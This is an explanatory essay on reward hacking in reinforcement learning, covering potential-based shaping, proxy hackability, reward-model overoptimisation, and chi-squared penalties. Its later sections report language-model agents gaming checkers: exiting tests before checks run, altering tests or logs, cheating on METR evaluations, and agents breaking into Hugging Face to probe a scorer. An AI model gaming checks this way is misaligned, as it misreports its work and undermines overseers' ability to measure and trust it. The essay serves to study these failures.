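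If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius takes the bicycle about 40 metres towards the goal and 40 metres back. With a made-up reward of 1 point per metre towards the goal, the agent earns about 40 points per lap and gets no closer. Subtracting 1 point for every metre away from the goal would cancel the gain. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they eventually solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

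David Andre and Astro Teller had similar trouble with a soccer-playing robot. They rewarded it for touching the ball, since a team needs possession to score. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as it could. *Evolving Team Darwin United*, their paper on a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulation league, explains the purpose of such rewards. Andre and Teller thought it next to impossible to produce good players from the final score alone, so they also rewarded good play when nobody scored. One fix for the vibrating would be to penalize the robot for losing the ball by as much as they reward it for gaining the ball.

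In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players normally try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, yet scored higher than human players did on average. The task reward was the game's own score, not an extra reward added to speed up learning. OpenAI suggested ways to replace it, such as having the agent learn from human demonstrations or feedback.

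AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a much smaller boat race. The boat should do laps of a ring-shaped track, and it earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the direction the arrow points. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures how well the agent does what the designers intended.

Suppose the ring has eight tiles, every other one with an arrow. Entering an arrow tile the right way earns 3 points, and every step costs 1. A boat doing laps then alternates between +2 and −1. A boat that keeps entering an arrow tile and backing out receives the same sequence, so no discount factor can make the laps better. Leike and colleagues built the environment to expose this failure and did not offer a repair. Charging the boat 3 points for backing out of an arrow tile would work, because going back and forth would lose 2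 points per cycle while laps would still earn 4 points each. Newer systems still fall into the same loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) saw a language model step back and forth between two tiles.

### Added rewards that cancel out

Matching each reward with an equal charge for undoing the progress is the idea behind a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. They give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For a step from s to s′, the designer adds

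F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. Whatever function Φ the designer chooses, a policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa.

Klassen illustrates this with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal brings 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move, going forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If the four positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still brings 3 extra points, but a backward move costs 3 extra. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

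The proof for a whole run takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, ending in s_T after T steps. The added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and all the later terms. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

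The agent can't change −Φ(s₀), because it doesn't control where it starts. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, that term is zero as long as the end state has potential 0. In both cases, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so they can't make one policy better than another.

The same argument works starting from any state. The value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so their order doesn't change. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the added reward is nearly optimal without it.

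Ng and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary. Apart from the rescaling familiar from utility theory, any other change to the reward may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace some well-known bugs in training with added rewards to rewards that are not based on a potential. The bicycle's reward is an example, because riding in a full circle returns the bicycle to the same place with more points.

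**End states.** A program normally stops giving rewards when the episode ends, so the designer has to set the potential to 0 at every end state, including failures. Suppose the bicycle's potential is 100 minus its distance from the goal in metres, and the episode ends if it falls over. Under this formula, a fall 10 metres short of the goal adds 90γᵀ points to the run, so the agent gains by falling close to the goal. Setting the potential to 0 for the fall removes this term.

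Klassen states the end-state condition only for γ = 1. With γ below 1, one can treat a finished run as staying in its end state forever and receiving (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) at every further step. Discounted to the start of the run, these rewards sum to −γᵀΦ(s_T) and cancel the leftover term. A program that stops when the run ends never adds these rewards, so the end state's potential has to be 0.

**Choosing the potential.** The theorem permits any potential, but some help the agent much more than others. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be each state's value under the best policy. For the delivery cart with an empty crossing and γ = 0.9, those values are 10.1 on square 1, 9 on square 2 once it has the parcel, and 10 on square 3. Driving on from square 1 then earns 2 + 0.9 × 9 − 10.1 = 0 points, while stopping there earns 0.9 × 10.1 − 10.1 = −1.01. The cart can therefore learn from the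 immediate reward that stopping is a mistake, before the effect of the delivery has spread back through the table.

Nobody knows these values before training, but a rough estimate can be enough. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid where the agent loses 1 point per step. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A move towards the goal therefore brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer on average, so they estimated the remaining steps as the distance divided by 0.8 and used the negative of that as the potential. On a 10 × 10 grid, the far corner is 18 squares away and has a potential of −22.5. They also tried half this potential. In a second task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. The state included which flags the agent had collected, much as an automaton records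 progress through a formula. They report that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

### Making compliance rewards harmless

An agent can earn potential-based rewards by standing still. Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At 100 metres, standing still for one step earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point. If the agent stood still forever, these points would add up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Riding to the goal also earns a discounted total of 100 extra points, however long it takes, because the run starts at potential −100 and ends at 0.

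The restraining bolt's compliance reward can work in the same way. The derivation that follows is not taken from the published work on restraining bolts. Suppose the agent keeps its norm throughout, so the bolt pays r at every step. Give every state in which the episode is still running the potential −r/(1 − γ). A step between two such states then brings

γ × (−r/(1 − γ)) + r/(1 − γ) = r.

So the steady reward is already potential-based, except on the last step. The end state has potential 0, so the last step should give a reward of r/(1 − γ), which is 10r at γ = 0.9, instead of r.

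The cart's direct trip takes three steps, and with this correction its compliance rewards come to

r + 0.9r + 0.81 × 10r = 10r.

If the cart wastes two steps on the way, the trip takes five, and the total is

r + 0.9r + 0.81r + 0.729r + 0.6561 × 10r = 3.439r + 6.561r = 10r.

A cart that parks on square 1 forever also gets 10r. At r = 2, parking used to bring 20 points and the direct trip 15.52. With the correction, parking still brings 20, but the trip brings 10.1 + 20 = 30.1.

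**Violations.** On the final step, the agent gets the ordinary reward r only if it complies then. The designer must also give it an extra γr/(1 − γ), or 9r at γ = 0.9, even if it broke the norm. Otherwise one violation could make the agent lose far more than r, and how much more would depend on when the run ended.

For the small merchant example at r = 110, with the automaton reset after each violation, the totals change as follows:

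| Policy | Compliance reward alone | With the final payment |
|---|---|---|
| obey and deliver | 791.8 | **1,175.4** |
| take the wood | 787.3 | 1,170.9 |
| stay under attack | **863.2** | 1,089.7 |

Obeying and delivering is now the best policy. The figures in the last column are exactly 1,100 points above those under a penalty of 110, because the difference between rewarding compliance and punishing violations is now the same for any length of run.

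**Failures and time limits.** The merchant that stays under attack also receives the final reward when it reaches its damage limit. Giving this reward only for deliveries would create a new problem. Suppose the only road to the market leads through a forbidden area, and a time limit ends the episode after 15 steps. At γ = 0.9, staying at home would bring about 7.9r, while delivering with one violation on the way would bring at least 9r. Raising r to enforce the norm would then increase the incentive to break it.

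The correction changes which policy is best, but a steady reward can still mislead an agent during learning if its value estimates start at zero. Starting every estimate at r/(1 − γ), where r is the steady reward and γ is the discount factor, prevents this. With r = 10 and γ = 0.9, every estimate starts at 100. An idle step then gives a new target of 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, so the estimate doesn't change.

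With both changes, the agent learns from the same differences as it would under penalties. A designer who is free to choose should therefore use penalties, because they do not require detecting the end of every episode. The correction is more useful when someone wants to keep an existing compliance reward.

Potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so if all of the norm's reward were potential-based, the cart would keep driving through occupied crossings. The corrected bolt changes the cart's behaviour only because it withholds r for each violation.

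### When the task reward is wrong

Adding a potential-based reward doesn't change which policy is best under the task reward, even if the designer doesn't want that policy. In CoastRunners, a potential that rises along the course could help the agent find the finish sooner. But once the agent had discovered the lagoon, it would still score more by circling there.

A potential-based reward also could not make the boat in the gridworld race do laps. Without discounting, such a reward adds up to zero over any route that returns to its starting state. That is the right result for the bicycle, but it also applies to laps. The designer has to put the reward for laps into the task reward itself, or end the race after a set number of laps and include the number completed in the state.

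Designers often use the same rewards to specify what an agent should accomplish and to guide its learning. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two and propose writing the specification as a logical formula. When every run lasts a fixed number of steps H, a designer can turn the formula into a reward by giving 1 point after step H if the run satisfied it. The agent can't change when the point arrives, so the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. If the agent rarely earns the point during training, a potential could guide it without changing the specification.

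When a task has no fixed length, discounting can make the task reward wrong. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which the agent only has to reach a target eventually. One action gets it there at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps it elsewhere forever. The other takes it to a waiting place, from which it moves to the target with probability ε at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at the target. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first action is worth 4.5 points and the second only about 0.74. The agent therefore chooses the first, although the second is better by the designer's own standard. No potential would change its choice, and for any γ below 1, some ε is small enough to cause the same problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues also cite a proof that for some such open-ended requirements,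 no discounted reward works in every environment.

Designers sometimes add rewards to change the best policy. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) describes a robot that receives extra rewards for getting closer to its goal, facing it, accelerating smoothly, and not swinging its steering near the goal. The paper says that some of these terms are not strictly potential-based. Such terms may be what a designer needs to express a preference about how the robot should drive, but the theorem then does not protect against loops.

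*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of competition solutions, describes a team that dealt with this risk by trial and error. The task was to make a simulated skeleton walk at a required velocity. The original penalty for not moving was so small that agents stood still, so the team multiplied it by eight, with a cap of 12, to make standing still lose slightly more reward than it earned. The team then added terms to improve the gait. When it tried positive rewards, the agents pursued those instead of the competition's score, so it used only penalties, such as one for failing to bend the knees.

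That choice avoids rewarding the agent for bending its knees on the spot, but penalties can also add up over a run. The team limited the total penalty so that the reward for a single step stayed between −11 and 10. If a fall ends the episode and an early attempt at walking earns −2 per step, falling over at once gives a higher total reward than practising.

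## Why optimisation favours the cheaper reward

An agent that keeps collecting the same small reward may have found the best policy for the reward it was given, or it may have stopped exploring before it found a better one. The two look the same from outside, but the designer has to change the reward in the first case and make the agent explore more in the second.

Suppose an agent starts on the first of five squares in a row, with a prize just past the fifth. On every square it can go forward or press a button, which earns 1 point and puts it back on the first square. Reaching the prize takes five moves and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, pressing the button forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. A prize of P points is worth 0.9⁴P, or about 0.656P, at the start.

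| | Prize of 12 points | Prize of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| value of pressing the button forever | **10** | 10 |
| value of fetching the prize | 7.9 | **13.1** |
| after little exploration, the agent usually | presses the button | presses the button |
| after thorough exploration, the agent | presses the button | fetches the prize |

With a prize of 12, pressing the button is the best policy. An agent that happens to fetch the prize early in training will stop once it learns how much reward the button gives, so more training makes the problem worse.

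With a prize of 20, the agent would do better to fetch the prize, but it has to find it first. While all its estimates are zero, it chooses at random and has a 1 in 32 chance of going forward five times in a row. Once it presses the button on a square, it prefers the button there, as with a steady compliance reward. Suppose this has happened on all five squares, and the agent takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. Half of those actions are forward moves, so it goes forward with probability 0.05 at each step, and makes five forward moves in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts.

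To tell the two cases apart, a designer can score a policy that does the task, such as a human demonstration, using the proxy reward, discount factor and time limit from training. If the demonstration scores higher than the agent, the agent has failed to find a better policy. If it scores lower, the reward is probably at fault, although a clumsy demonstration could also explain the result. Continuing training from the demonstrated policy would help to show which explanation is right. With a prize of 12, the agent would return to the button, and with a prize of 20 it would keep fetching the prize.

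In the small merchant example at γ = 0.9, the reward is faulty because staying under attack brings more reward than obeying and delivering. The reward in CoastRunners is probably faulty too, since the boat outscored human players. Other loops come from poor exploration. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a 2019 report by Marin Toromanoff and colleagues on agents in three Atari games, including Kangaroo and Bank Heist. These agents repeated a loop that brought a small reward, although better policies existed.

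Better exploration can also uncover new faults in the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. One agent learned to turn cartwheels and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an answer, without discounting (γ = 1). A model trained this way can't collect reward by delaying the end of its answer, but it still has to balance using strategies that already score well against trying new ones.

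### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π. A proxy reward is *hackable* with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

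Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never ranks a truly worse set of rooms above a better one.

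A robot trained on an unhackable proxy may still not clean the house. Under the second proxy, it earns full marks whether or not it cleans the kitchen, so it has no reason to clean it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make such ties central to their explanation of reward hacking. They hypothesise that any evaluator compresses what people want into a simple score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same, and that training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

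The second proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

- The robot always cleans the attic and nothing else. The proxy gives 1 point, and the true reward is 1.
- The robot always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. The proxy gives 0.9 points, and the true reward is 1.9.

The first policy scores higher under the proxy, although the second is better. If the robot always cleaned the attic when following the second policy, the two would score the same. A slightly lower probability of cleaning it makes the worse policy score higher.

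This works in any environment because a policy's value is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. A small change in how often the agent does something therefore changes the value only a little. Suppose two policies have the same value under the proxy, but one has a higher value under the true reward. Shifting that policy slightly towards behaviour with a lower proxy value makes its proxy value lower than the other policy's. If the shift is small enough, its true value is still higher.

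Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, only two kinds of proxy avoid this problem, unless the true reward rates every policy the same. The first kind ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, as when the designer doubles every reward or adds a potential-based reward. The second kind rates every policy the same, so the agent learns nothing from it.

Considering only policies close to the best under the proxy doesn't help, since there is still room for small shifts. Neither does considering only nearly deterministic policies. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies it ranked differently are tied, but no pair has yet changed places. The deterministic policies in a finite environment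 form a finite set, which is why the second proxy was safe for a robot that never acts at random.

The definition requires only that two such policies exist, however unlikely an agent is to learn them. A robot that washes dishes gets no proxy reward for solving climate change, which makes its proxy hackable, but it is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues give this example and admit that their definition may be too strict. They also say that designers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

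Training searches for policies that raise the proxy reward rather than choosing policies at random, so it is much more likely to find a policy with a high proxy reward and a low true reward than the reverse. Experiments are needed to measure how often it finds such a policy.

### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, a simulated diabetes patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave part of the true reward the wrong weight. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in only some places. They then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

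In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of these, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average journey, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged.

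In a made-up example, 19 cars travel on the motorway at 30 metres per second and one is stationary on the slip road, so the average speed is 28.5. If that car merges and all 20 slow down to 28, the average is 28. The proxy, average speed, is therefore higher when the car stays on the slip road, even though its passengers never arrive.

The other cases are less clear-cut. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin, which is a failure only if cost matters more than the patient's health. In four of the nine cases the true reward did not fall, which supports the objection that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

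More recent work supports part of this account. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true measure. The score on the complete tests rose to 0.49 after about 100 training steps, but further training lowered it to 0.12 while the proxy score climbed to 0.86.

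Pan and colleagues warned that sudden shifts come with little notice. Their detectors compared each agent with a trusted one, and every detector did little better than chance on at least one task. Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what the tests failed to check. Its answers may serve as a warning sign, because they predicted later hacking while the visible rate of hacking was still low.

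It is much less certain whether larger models hack more. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, reports that stronger models have smaller gaps between the two, though even the strongest have some gap. Nearly all the models do well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones do much worse on the hidden tests. These results don't directly contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who trained agents of different sizes on the same faulty reward, because the models in *SpecBench* differ in much more than size. A weak model may also fail the hidden tests simply because it can't write the program.

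For similar reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models. But it cites one comparison within a single family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases on a test of tool use, against 13.9 per cent for a variant with further reinforcement learning. This suggests training matters, whatever the size of the model.

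### Too much optimisation against a learned reward

Chatbot designers usually can't write a formula for a good answer, so they train a *reward model*, a network that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and use its score as the proxy. Measuring how far such a proxy can be trusted would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

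They optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the result had moved from the original language model, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new policy's answers. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

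- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy model. In both cases, the gold score first rises and then falls. For best-of-n sampling, it peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the whole gain has disappeared.

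Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores, but proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, though the study compared only these two sizes.

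*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

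√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the most they can do is identify the best of those. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of n answers exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41 per cent. The limit on divergence should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimising.

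Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two fit almost equally well. The data do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or a trained policy.

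### Staying close to a trusted policy

A proxy usually looks sensible because it works for ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. Given a *base policy*, such as a model of human driving, the proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

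This partly answers the objection to the earlier definition, because it counts only a loss that optimisation actually causes. It also explains why Pan and colleagues could find hacking even where the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so their behaviour is little evidence of how well the proxy tracks the true reward there.

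The remedy is to optimise the proxy while penalising visits to states and actions that are rare under the base policy. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*

χ² = (the sum of μ_new(s, a)²/μ_base(s, a)) − 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

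with each gain over the base policy measured in that reward's standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose cars under the base policy spend 1 per cent of their time stationary on the slip road, and r is 0.6. If a new policy raises this to 2 per cent and changes nothing else, χ² is about 0.01, and the bound guarantees an improvement once the proxy has risen by 0.08 standard deviations. If the new policy raises the share to 50 per cent, χ² is about 24, and the proxy would have to rise by 3.9 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

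Chatbot designers commonly use a KL penalty on the model's choice of actions instead, but this has two weaknesses. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more often a policy does something, so it penalises very unusual behaviour only mildly. Small changes in action can also add up. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at every step eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

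Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, with traffic and diabetes in thousands. Higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
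| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In every task, optimising the proxy with no penalty did far worse than the base policy, while adding the χ² penalty did better than the base policy. In the pandemic task, however, the penalty closed only a small part of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the gridworld, agents trained on the true reward scored lower than those trained with the χ² penalty, presumably because they explored poorly and did not find the best policy for their own reward.

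These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best strength for each, judged by the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. For the chatbot, switching from KL to χ² also brings only a small improvement. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the best gold score for a given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

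Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the guarantee is weak in the worst case. They train the agent against the least favourable true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and report better worst-case results than the earlier method in all their environments. The designer still has to supply r, which nobody can measure directly while the true reward is unknown.

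Both guarantees cover only policies that keep to states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. Liu and colleagues point out that outside those states and actions, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be. A penalty of this kind would discourage a delivery cart from parking on an empty street, which a trusted driver rarely does, but it would equally discourage the cart from taking a good route that no trusted driver had taken.

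## Easy reward in the training of language-model agents

A language model usually gets a single reward when it finishes an answer, so it can't earn more by dawdling the way the merchant did. But the reward depends on a check of the answer, and passing that check may take less work than doing the task. The problem grew when developers began training models to write programs and use computers, because these models can sometimes read or change the software that checks their work.

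### How a check becomes a reward

Wang and colleagues describe three sources of reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model trained on people's preferences. A cheaper version replaces the people with another AI model that judges the answers. For programming and mathematics, developers can use an automatic checker, such as a set of tests. Such a checker often tests only the final answer, which a model may reach by guessing, so it can be easier to exploit than it seems.

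Most of the training experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the checker scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

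Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. Seven are honest and fail, while the eighth passes by a shortcut. With 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each attempt's value is its difference from the average divided by the standard deviation, which is 2.65 for the shortcut and −0.38 for each honest attempt, so training favours the shortcut. Once all eight attempts use it, they all score the average of 1, and the reward no longer changes the model. A developer who sees only the scores would think the model had mastered the task.

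Wang and colleagues sort shortcuts by what the model exploits. Some answers gain points for features that graders tend to like, such as length or agreement with the user. Others contain fabricated reasoning or exploit the biases of an AI judge. An agent with access to a computer may also alter the tests or logs.

Some tests have the same weakness as the crossing rule on an empty street. If a test program reports a pass unless a check fails, a submission that ends before any check runs will pass.

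To measure such shortcuts, researchers need a second check that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses one with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A leaky checker supplies the reward, and a strict one audits the same programs. If the leaky checker passed 90 per cent of the programs and the strict one passed 30 per cent, at least 60 per cent would have earned reward without meeting the strict standard.

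### Language models in the gridworlds

AI Safety Gridworlds, the collection that includes the boat race, also separates the observed reward from a hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao turned nine of these environments into text and gave them to four language models that had not been trained on them. The prompts contained the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps in each environment.

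| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. In Tomato Watering, an agent can make the tomatoes look watered without watering them.

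An agent can also earn a high hidden reward by accident. Safe Interruptibility tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 25 points of observed reward and 10 of hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its run stopped before it had fully converged. The gap between observed and hidden reward was about 15 points at both sizes.

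In Boat Race, the trained models moved back and forth on one arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters they earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. None of the changes to training that Çağatan and Zhao tried removed the hacking:

- a variant of GRPO that compares single steps as well as whole episodes
- a prompt that encouraged exploration
- a longer record of the agent's recent moves
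- a bonus for varied output, which had no useful effect when small and made the model incoherent when large

They blame poor exploration, since the models settled on a rewarding move before trying anything else. For Boat Race, the reward itself seems a better explanation. With the ring track and rewards assumed earlier, 50 steps bring 25 points whether the boat does laps or goes back and forth. The models that went back and forth earned about 22 and the model that did laps earned 24, so finding the laps would hardly have raised their reward. The effect of the exploration prompt in Absent Supervisor also supports this explanation. The prompt made the model look around for longer, but the model still settled on the shortcut once it found it.

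Island Navigation fits their explanation better. The smaller models headed for the water, which ends the episode, because drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering about. One run at 14 billion parameters found the real goal and scored close to the maximum.

Stating the goal in the prompt helped an untrained model. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the prompt included an instruction to complete laps. This was still less than half the hidden reward Qwen3-235B-Thinking received without that instruction.

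### Cheating by the strongest models

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were cheating on its tests, and that OpenAI's o3 did so more than others. A year later, cheating made it hard for METR to measure a model's abilities at all.

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test with over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate then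 depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

A made-up example shows why the differences are so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the tester excludes the attempts that cheated, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon exceeds 16 hours only under the last rule, and the tester can't measure by how much without longer tasks.

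METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. This knowledge can be more useful to an agent than an answer key, because a flaw in the scorer may help with every task it scores.

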